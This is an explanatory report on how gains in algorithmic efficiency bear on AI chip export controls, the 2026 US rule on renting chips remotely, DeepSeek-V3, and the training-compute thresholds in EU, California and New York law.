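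The measure that matters depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues describe one programmer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Success can't exceed 100%, so this programmer will eventually see little difference between the two models. Another programmer wants to hand over the longest possible project and will keep benefiting from the larger model. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute is useless against people, but it still helps a program beat other programs.

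On measures with a limit, private progress would slow convergence but not prevent it, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. Fogelson and colleagues stress that this is a long-run result, and frontier models may pull further ahead for years before then.

### Why spending on compute may keep rising

Better algorithms could also increase demand for chips. An essay from Epoch AI argues that they make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same money buys a more capable model. It also argues that they make AI services cheaper, so people use AI in place of other things, including human labor. When DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, many commentators expected demand for chips to fall instead.

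Supporters of this view often cite the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases total consumption. According to the essay, this is a poor argument because greater efficiency in today's energy markets usually reduces consumption. The essay's own argument is based on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI when its price falls relative to other goods. As long as AI is a small part of the economy, a fall in price by a factor F multiplies spending on AI by roughly F^(σ − 1), where σ is the elasticity. If the price falls 231-fold, spending triples when σ is 1.2 and falls to a third when σ is 0.8. Nobody has measured σ well enough to predict the outcome for AI.

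The essay's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. More recent chip data from Epoch AI show the same pattern, with quarterly spending rising from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Performance per dollar also rose 2.5-fold, so quarterly purchases of computing power rose about 40-fold. Rising chip rental prices in 2026 also suggest that efficiency gains have not left chips idle.

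This is strong evidence that better algorithms have not been enough to reduce spending, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. Spending might have grown anyway, because larger models performed better and investors expected large profits. Separating these causes would require knowing how much companies would have spent if algorithms had stopped improving.

Who benefits also depends on the type of improvement. Distillation mainly helps followers, but DeepSeek's changes to the network's design should also work in the largest training runs, so they give leaders a reason to train even bigger models.

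Growth might end as it did for earlier computing hardware. As that hardware became cheaper, its share of the US economy rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. According to the Epoch AI essay, AI could follow the same path if it remains a tool for routine tasks. But if AI could do all human work, companies might spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. That would be about 60% of the economy, compared with about 0.6% for all computing hardware when the essay appeared.

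Convergence and rising spending can coexist for a time, since leaders are assumed to spend 3.57 times more each year even in the meek-models argument. The disagreement is over whether that spending will keep paying off. Leaders will struggle to recover the cost of larger runs if customers mostly want tasks that cheap models can do nearly perfectly, but larger budgets will keep bringing an advantage if customers will pay for ever longer and harder projects. Fogelson and colleagues therefore suggest studying how revenue grows with investment in compute. If revenue stops keeping up, leaders may slow their spending, and the gap in compute itself could shrink.

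## The argument from compute efficiency to control of chips

Better algorithms have not yet stopped AI companies from wanting more chips, so a government that controls chips may be able to influence what those companies build. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. A developer's capability depends on its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods.
2. An efficiency gain multiplies compute that someone must still possess.
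3. Governments can count, locate and withhold chips, but can hardly do the same with ideas.
4. Finding better algorithms itself takes compute.

If all four are true, limits on chips also slow algorithmic progress, and the progress that still occurs determines how long those limits keep a capability out of reach.

### Compute as a unit and as a cause

The first premise is partly true by definition, because effective compute counts every improvement as extra compute, whatever its source. Measuring progress this way doesn't show that compute caused it.

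Measuring progress in other units would draw attention to other policies. If researchers measured it by the data needed to reach a fixed capability, policymakers would ask who owns good data and who may copy it. If they measured it by researchers' time, the obvious policy targets would be hiring, visas and trade secrets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the inventors of the transformer used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had, so in that case human skill made the difference.

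Scaling-law experiments are better evidence that compute is a cause. Researchers keep the method the same and increase the compute, and the loss falls predictably. But when Patel and Han kept compute the same and improved the data, their models also got much better.

Control of chips can work even if chips are not the main cause of progress, as long as they are necessary and hard to replace. Nobody can train a model without chips, but a developer with half the chips it wants can pay for better data or hire better researchers. Past compute-equivalent gains show what such substitutes achieved when chips were fairly plentiful, which may be a poor guide to what a developer would achieve when chips are scarce.

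### When a small amount is enough

The second premise is arithmetically correct, since any efficiency multiplied by zero chips is zero. But governments control only large quantities of chips, and if the compute needed for a capability keeps falling, it eventually drops below the controlled amount.

A server with eight H100 chips, running for a year at half its peak speed, performs about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would come within reach of that server in about six years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or in three years if it improves tenfold.

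Those dates may be too early, because methods that save more compute in larger runs help a single server less than they help a big data center. For other capabilities, the dates are too late. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialized models, such as ones for military use, could be dangerous without ever needing much compute. They also recommend leaving small-scale computing out of hardware governance, partly to protect privacy. That limit is sensible, but it means chip controls can only delay the spread of a capability whose compute requirement keeps falling, and governments need other tools for models that never needed much compute to train.

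### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Sastry and colleagues base the third premise on four properties of AI chips:

- Detectability: large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, in data centers that draw a lot of power.
- Excludability: a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical object.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and work out how much calculation they can do.
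- Concentrated supply: a few companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the machines that print the finest circuits.

Algorithms, data and trained models have the first two properties to a lesser degree, because anyone can copy them easily and the original owner still has them. The paper lists ways to use this difference, including an international registry of chips, reports from cloud companies about large training runs, and hardware that needs several parties' permission before a risky run can start. Its authors disagree about which of these are desirable, and some of the technology still needs basic research.

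Smuggling weakens excludability. US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its list of restricted companies on November 23, 2026, after months of delay.

A company in China can get around export controls by renting chips abroad. It can send its training program to a data center in Malaysia and receive the finished model over the internet. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Michael Lawler, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, told Congress that physical export controls do not apply to this. The House has passed Lawler's bill to cover remote access.

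Someone who copies a trained model doesn't even have to pay to rent chips for training. The model's parameters, or weights, are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file benefits from the training compute without needing the chips that supplied it. Running the model still takes chips, so chip controls can still limit, to some extent, how widely the copier uses it. But the copier doesn't need the huge cluster that made the original developer easy to find.

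Ideas can also be controlled to some extent. Leading companies keep their methods secret, which can delay rivals. But while a government can order a chip supplier to stop shipping, it has no comparable way to recall a method once researchers have published it.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first systematic test of the fourth premise. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started with two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and traced the innovations in their training back through the earlier models they were based on. This gave 36 innovations that developers had used, rather than ones that other papers had only cited. They included the transformer, optimizers, ways of splitting work across many chips, and methods of cleaning data.

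For each innovation, Barnett read the original paper and added up the compute for every model trained in it, including the comparison runs. Barnett also recorded the speed of the hardware, because an experiment can use little total compute and still need very fast hardware. For example, a new way of dividing a network among thousands of chips gives mathematically the same result as before, so researchers can check it with only a few steps of training, but they need a great many chips to do so. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of FLOP.

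Among the rest, compute use grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4) and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. Both grew faster than compute per dollar, so researchers were spending more as well as getting cheaper chips.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a cap on compute would have ruled out. Either a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

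The list of innovations gives a less reassuring picture once one separates the recent ones. This table counts how many papers used no more than each amount of compute:

| Cap on a paper's experiments | All 36 innovations | The eight from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 14 | 0 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 | 0 |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 | 1 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 | 8 |

A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed half of the innovations since 2014 but none of those from 2024. Barnett expects the upward trend in compute to continue, with a typical paper in 2028 using about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Caps near those levels, which are 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train leading models in 2025, might then slow progress.

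Developers may have used more compute than they needed, though. Most of the 2024 innovations came from Meta and DeepSeek, which had large clusters and good reason to test a method thoroughly before risking an expensive training run. With less compute, they would probably have run smaller tests and stopped unpromising ones sooner. But the figures also leave out some compute, because papers rarely report failed experiments, and Barnett did not count the later work needed to show that a method holds up at scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, describing many changes that look good in small tests but not in large ones.

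The hardware result is weaker than the FLOP result. Barnett found the hardware speed for only 23 innovations, and the missing ones include ten of the twelve that used more than 10²² FLOP, so the estimated share possible with eight H100s is probably too high. A researcher with eight H100s could still match the FLOP of all but four of the papers within a year, but couldn't test how 3,000 chips work together, however long they waited.

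Barnett's count also treats every innovation as equally valuable. The transformer accounts for most of the measured gain in the LSTM study, yet the experiments behind it used only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and ran on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips. A strict cap on compute in 2017 would not have prevented the transformer's invention.

Barnett also raises the possibility that a cap on compute could work against its own purpose. Researchers short of compute might turn to methods that take little compute to discover and work best in small training runs, and these methods would make the capped amount of compute more useful.

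### Scale-dependent gains under a cap

Caps could also slow progress in a way that Barnett's count doesn't capture. Part of measured progress comes from growing compute, and caps could end that part even if researchers kept having ideas at the same rate.

Under a compute cap, a developer with a fixed budget would keep whatever a scale-dependent method saves at that budget, but would lose the extra saving that came each year from using more compute. People sometimes overstate this loss by implying that scale-dependent gains would vanish entirely.

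The LSTM study allows a rough estimate of the difference. Its curves show a gain of 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023 with growing compute, but only 1.5-fold to 1.6-fold a year with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. So a freeze would have removed about 40% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. This estimate assumes that researchers would have made the same discoveries under the freeze, and it depends on the study's long extrapolation.

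That assumption is fairly safe for the transformer, which already showed a large advantage in small runs, but less safe for Hoffmann's correction to the balance between model size and data. According to Barnett, the experiments behind that correction took about 10²³ FLOP. Researchers limited to 10²¹ FLOP might never have found it, but they would have lost little without it, since the older advice wastes much compute only in large runs. Ideas that take a lot of compute to find may therefore be of little use to researchers under the cap.

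Barnett and Josephson disagree about export controls. Barnett thinks rival countries already have enough hardware to keep finding better algorithms. Josephson thinks controls will slow them, because the largest gains, perhaps 99% of the cumulative total, come from methods that need scale. That percentage comes mostly from the transformer and methods derived from it, so it is weak evidence about who will find the next idea. Josephson has a stronger case that a country with few chips would get less out of methods that need scale, wherever they came from.

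### Automated research with the number of chips fixed

So far people have done most AI research. If AI systems did all of it, better algorithms might let the same chips run better systems, or more of them, which would then find still better algorithms. If this loop could run fast enough, controls on new chips would come too late to matter.

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains the parameter that usually determines this in economic models, the returns to research (r). Each time the total research done doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. If doubling efficiency also doubles the research the AI systems do each month, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer and the acceleration fades. If r is 1.4, each takes 24% less time, and progress keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

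Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that these estimates are too low because they assume efficiency has grown threefold a year. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, replacing threefold with tenfold multiplies it by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. That would put many of the estimates well above 1.

Ho accepts this correction but adds an opposite one. The models assume that all of the growth in efficiency came from research, but some of it came from larger training runs, which would not be possible with a fixed stock of chips. If larger runs accounted for 40% of the growth, as in the rough estimate above, r would fall by 40%. Together, the two corrections would multiply r by only about 1.3, which leaves the answer about as uncertain as before.

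Automated researchers might get around a shortage of training compute by finding methods that suit the available budget, or by improving the data and practice tasks. Ho considers data the more serious possibility, because the evidence for scale dependence comes from network design and has little bearing on data. But Ho also asks why people have not already found such improvements if they are easy. Ho leans against a dramatic acceleration and gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

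Research also uses chips for experiments, and the AI agents that slightly improved the NanoGPT record needed thousands of training runs. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic doesn't show whether automation would speed up research with a fixed supply of chips, because Anthropic's compute was still growing. Nobody has yet observed a leading company automate its research while its supply of chips stayed the same.

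### What DeepSeek-V3 shows about export controls

US export controls on China are the closest thing to a real test of the whole argument. Since October 2022, the US has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which performed about as well as the best open models. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, while Meta used 30.84 million on the H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B. The H800 has slower links between chips than the H100 but does arithmetic just as fast, so Llama took about 11 times as much compute as V3.

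DeepSeek showed that a company can reach a high level of capability with far fewer chips than a rival used. A cluster of 2,000 H800s could finish its training run in 58 days. DeepSeek did this with a mixture-of-experts network, a form of attention that stores less information, and low-precision arithmetic. Any rule that treated Llama's 30 million chip-hours as the amount needed to train such a model would have failed within five months.

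The figure of 2.788 million GPU hours for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out earlier research and failed runs. Five of the innovations in Barnett's list came from DeepSeek, and the experiments in the papers that introduced them used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The final run probably took between 3 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming that the chips achieved 30% to 50% of their peak speed. The published experiments alone therefore add between a tenth and a fifth to the compute used in the final run.

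The 11-fold difference also doesn't measure how much better DeepSeek's algorithms were. Even if algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, five months of progress at that rate would cut the compute needed by only a factor of 2.6. DeepSeek may have been ahead of the trend, but Llama 3.1 405B also used an unusually large amount of compute for what it could do, and the two companies trained on different data.

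V3 is not evidence that export controls fail, because the controls had not stopped DeepSeek from getting its chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules, and the US did not ban its sale to China until a year later. The methods that saved DeepSeek the most are also among those that work best at scale, according to Josephson, so the company still needed a sizable cluster to use them. We don't know what DeepSeek would have built with ten times as many chips or with none.

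### The rule on renting chips

By 2026, renting had become the most obvious gap in chip export controls. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs those controls, took effect on November 19. It requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center in the world that the supplier knows will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule is not an outright ban, since officials will decide each application individually, and it exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

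A separate license requirement covers advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporters file regular reports.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it 15,824 units, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s.

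A data center just below the threshold could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. It could also have hosted any of the 23 experiments for which Barnett found the hardware speed, since the largest used less than two thirds of its computing power. The rule therefore mainly affects the largest training runs and services with many users, and has much less effect on individual experiments that lead to better algorithms. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of hardware, it also permits more capable models as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, then two years from now 758 H100s could do what takes about 6,800 today.

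A customer might try to rent just under the limit at several sites. The rule counts data centers together if a network links them so that they share work and copy data as one system. This should catch a single training run spread over several buildings, but an operator could argue about what counts as linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on that point. Barnett notes that better methods for training across distant sites would make any limit on cluster size harder to enforce.

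The same rule formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which officials had never enforced. The repeal removes an export control category for the weights of certain AI models. US policy has therefore moved further toward controlling chips and away from controlling model weights, which can be copied and used without the chips that trained the model.

### The dispute over the rule

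The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not the bureau itself, had written and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that they had never seen such a case before. The Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over how to regulate chip sales abroad.

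The law firm Morrison Foerster has a narrower complaint, that some of the rule's claims about the past are contestable. These claims concern whether operators whose data centers served Chinese companies before November were already breaking the law, which matters a great deal to those who built the sites when renting seemed legal.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply US law abroad (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, but they left the dispute over chips unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

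Third countries bear some of the burden. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and its trade minister said operators should comply with the US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that projects counting on Chinese demand are now at risk. Enforcement depends on governments that gain little from it, and the US has said it may punish countries that tolerate evasion.

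Rhodium Group estimates how US policy could change the compute gap, which is the ratio of the compute the US has installed to the compute Chinese companies can use anywhere. In one scenario, the US lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the licenses that let China buy Nvidia's H200. The estimates for 2030 depend on how fast China expands its own chip production.

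| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese expansion | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised renting | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In the same scenario, the 2027 gap would be about sixfold without strict enforcement, instead of twelvefold with it. If both countries benefit equally from better algorithms, and each puts the same share of its compute into its largest training run, doubling the gap delays China by the time it takes algorithmic efficiency to double. That is about eight months if efficiency triples each year, and less than four if it grows tenfold each year. Growth in China's own chip supply would shorten the delay further.

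American policymakers disagree about how much it would matter to delay China by a few months. According to Rhodium Group, one camp, which includes Anthropic, believes the US has a short period to use its lead in compute before AI can build its own successors. On this view, a delay of months could be decisive, and would also let American companies slow down for safety without losing the lead. The other camp includes Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026. It expects automated research to be another gradual step, and argues that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner and end its dependence on American ones.

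## Legal compute thresholds when the compute needed keeps falling

Governments also use training compute in domestic law to decide which AI models need oversight. A developer that trains a model with more than a set number of FLOP must meet requirements such as testing the model and reporting incidents. Legislators set this threshold once, but better methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability.

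### The numbers in law

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records, but kept this threshold.

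The compute threshold creates only a presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it, but they can argue that their model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute.

The European Commission can also change the compute threshold. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold as the frontier advances, while better algorithms suggest lowering it.

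California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

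California and New York made their compute thresholds harder to change than the EU's. California lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covers, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Instead, the state's technology department will advise the Legislature on the law's scope from 2027. In New York, a new office will recommend updates each year from 2028, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Both laws may also face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

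President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used the 10²⁶ threshold. It required companies to notify the government about training runs above that size, including planned ones, and to share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶. As far as outsiders can tell, no company released a model above the threshold while the order was in force.

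### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose a worrying capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, the same as the EU's threshold. The table shows how much compute it would need in three years at three rates of algorithmic progress: Patel and Han's result for public methods, the older central estimate, and Ho's guess for all training. The run costs about $13 million today, assuming H100 chips that run at half their peak speed and rent for $2.35 an hour. The table uses the same assumptions for cost.

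| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in three years | Rental cost | Time until the threshold is twice too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $3.4 million | 18 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | $490,000 | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 10²² FLOP | $13,000 | 4 months |

At the lowest rate, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to about a quarter of its original value over three years to keep covering this capability. One or two routine revisions would be enough to do this.

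At the middle rate, the threshold would have to fall 27-fold, with a revision about every eight months to keep it within a factor of two of the compute needed. It would end up below the compute used for Chinchilla in 2022, so it would cover many older models that lack the capability because their developers used less efficient methods. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, a somewhat lower threshold. Many small developers would face duties that legislators had meant for a few large ones.

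At the highest rate, the threshold would have to fall to about a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A training run of that size would cost $13,000, and no regulator can inspect everyone who can spend that much. Regulators would have to stop using compute to find such models and instead test the ones that people release or sell. This rate is the least likely to hold for the whole period, because methods that work best in large training runs would help less and less as the compute needed shrank.

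### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a threshold should serve as a first filter, because regulators can't examine every model closely and need an easy way to find the few that warrant it. Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, and cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold usually gets a weaker model. Capability tests and user numbers track risk better, but neither is available before the model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore have the threshold trigger notification and evaluation, and use the evaluation to decide which safeguards the model needs.

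On this view, old capabilities falling below the threshold matter less, because the largest developers keep using more compute and new capabilities tend to appear in their models first. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest current training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If a capability first appeared in a run of that size, the compute needed for it would stay above the EU threshold for 3.6 years if it fell 3-fold each year, or for 1.7 years if it fell 10-fold. With the American states' threshold of 10²⁶, those periods would be about 18 months and eight months.

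A threshold only provides that time, and regulators or others still have to use it to study the capability and prepare for its spread. Heim and Koessler say that the right threshold depends partly on how well society can cope. If power companies have already fixed the weaknesses that a hacking model could exploit, cheap copies of the model will do less harm.

Heim and Koessler are less convincing when they describe efficiency gains as gradual progress rather than circumvention. Their description mostly fits developers' intentions, but the resulting model is just as capable either way. Developers can also use distillation to stay below a threshold deliberately. New York's first text covered distilled versions of frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The replacement definition has no such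 clause. It counts later changes to an existing model, but probably not a student model trained from scratch. The EU's Act comes closer to covering distillation because one of its recitals counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, though it doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher.

### Hooker's objection

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that compute is a poor guide to risk. Newer small models can outperform much larger old ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. Better data and longer reasoning make a model more capable while adding little to its training compute. Scaling laws predict loss, but harm depends on particular abilities and on who uses them. Hooker expected fixed thresholds to fail and suggested thresholds that are updated as the field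 changes, with compute as one part of a broader index of risk.

For example, DeepSeek-V3's final training run probably falls below the EU's compute threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar quality, is well above it at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Among models from the same period, though, compute and capability are fairly closely related. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose compute it already knew, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error in its published examples was for another DeepSeek model, V2, where the estimate was 4.6 times the actual compute. A filter with errors of that size will miss some models but is far better than choosing at random.

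Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the rules that use them. Their reply is strongest for the EU, where the Commission can designate DeepSeek-V3 or any other model below the threshold. It is weaker for California and New York, whose definitions provide no way to cover a model below 10²⁶ operations.

### Counting the models above the line

A growing number of models exceed any fixed compute threshold, even as the compute needed for older capabilities falls below it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds. They expected the total compute used for AI to grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the pattern seen from 2017 to 2023.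 The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals for two of the years.

| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 10 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

Epoch AI has counted 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be above it. The list only covers models released by mid-2025, so it can't be used to check the forecast for 2026, but the count fits the range of 32 to 64 that Kumar and Manning gave for the end of 2025. This supports their method better than their own test did, because they tested it on 2020 to 2023, and the data they used to build it included those years.

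Outsiders also struggle to count the models above a threshold. Epoch AI considers only nine of its 33 estimates precise and gives no figure for eight models. The legal count will differ from outsiders' counts because EU law doesn't cover models available only in China, but may apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On the median forecast, 48 more models will exceed the compute threshold in 2028 alone. The unit could probably handle that many notifications, but testing every model carefully would be much harder.

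### Raising, lowering or tying the number to the frontier

Raising the threshold tenfold would reduce regulators' workload for only about two years. Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above 10²⁶ at the end of 2028, close to the 77 they expect above 10²⁵ at the end of 2026. If efficiency triples each year, regulators would also lose about two years of warning. Lowering the threshold would give them more warning but many more models to deal with. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving in either direction and don't commit to one.

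Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of that run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But capabilities would fall below it much sooner than below a fixed threshold, because the threshold would rise while the compute they need falls. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a capability that first appears in the largest run would be below the threshold within about ten months. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which a developer may keep secret.

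### Effective compute as a trigger

A threshold on effective compute, measured against a reference method named in the law, would adjust automatically as methods improve. A developer whose methods are three times as efficient as the reference would reach the threshold with a third of the physical compute, while an inefficient developer would reach it no sooner than before. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute tracks risk better than physical compute, but they consider it much harder to measure.

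A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ effective FLOP would apply to a training run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the gain from better algorithms were above 2.5. Ho and Berg's estimates of the gain from reasoning training alone ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the benchmark and the models. A company would therefore cite a benchmark with a small gain and the regulator one with a large gain, without either misstating the results.

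They could also argue about the baseline. In Gundlach et al.'s example, a developer using mixture-of-experts has a twofold gain over dense transformers, which would put this run at 8 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP, below the threshold. Measured against LSTMs, the same run would be far above it. To settle this, someone would have to extrapolate the reference method's curve to sizes nobody has trained, using data that mostly belongs to the company. Nobody can estimate effective compute to within 30%, the accuracy the Commission asks for with physical compute.

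AI companies have found the measure easier to use, because each compared its new model with its own earlier ones. OpenAI said in its *Preparedness Framework* (2023) that it would repeat its safety evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold increase in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, these increases take about three, six and eight months.

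A company that misjudged its efficiency gain by a factor of two would test a few months early or late, but under a law the same mistake could determine whether any duties apply to a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned extra evaluations after every three months of fine-tuning progress, apparently because they doubted that effective compute captured everything. All three companies have since rewritten these policies.

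### Testing models or regulating companies

Capability tests come closer than compute to measuring what regulators care about. The EU can already classify a model by its test results, however much compute was used to train it, and the Commission's research center has studied how compute, benchmarks and a model's reach could serve as criteria, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But a full test can't be run until training is over, and by then someone may already have copied the model. The results also depend on how much inference compute the evaluators allow. These are good reasons to keep compute as the first stage and make testing the second, as Heim and Koessler propose.

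New York has moved partway toward regulating companies instead of models. The first version of its RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended act uses annual revenue instead, with the same $500 million threshold as California. A spending threshold becomes less effective over time, much as a FLOP threshold does, because better algorithms reduce the amount a developer has to spend. A revenue threshold doesn't have this problem, but it exempts a well-funded start-up with few customers from the stricter duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

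Whether the law applies also still depends on compute. Even a company with huge revenue has no duties under it unless it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Dropping that condition would bring in all of a large company's models, including distilled ones, but it would not cover a small group that cheaply copies a dangerous capability. Such groups become more likely as compute requirements fall.

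### A ban above a threshold

All of these laws let developers train models of any size if they meet the conditions. Some researchers have considered banning training above a threshold. The falling compute requirement is a bigger problem for a ban, because a single missed model could defeat its purpose. Barnett's *The Closing Window* analyzes such a ban. Countries would prohibit training runs above a set size, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

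Falling compute requirements weaken this plan in two ways. A permitted run in a monitored data center might eventually be large enough to produce a dangerous model, so governments would have to lower the limit. A cluster below the size that inspectors monitor might also be enough, so they would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters.

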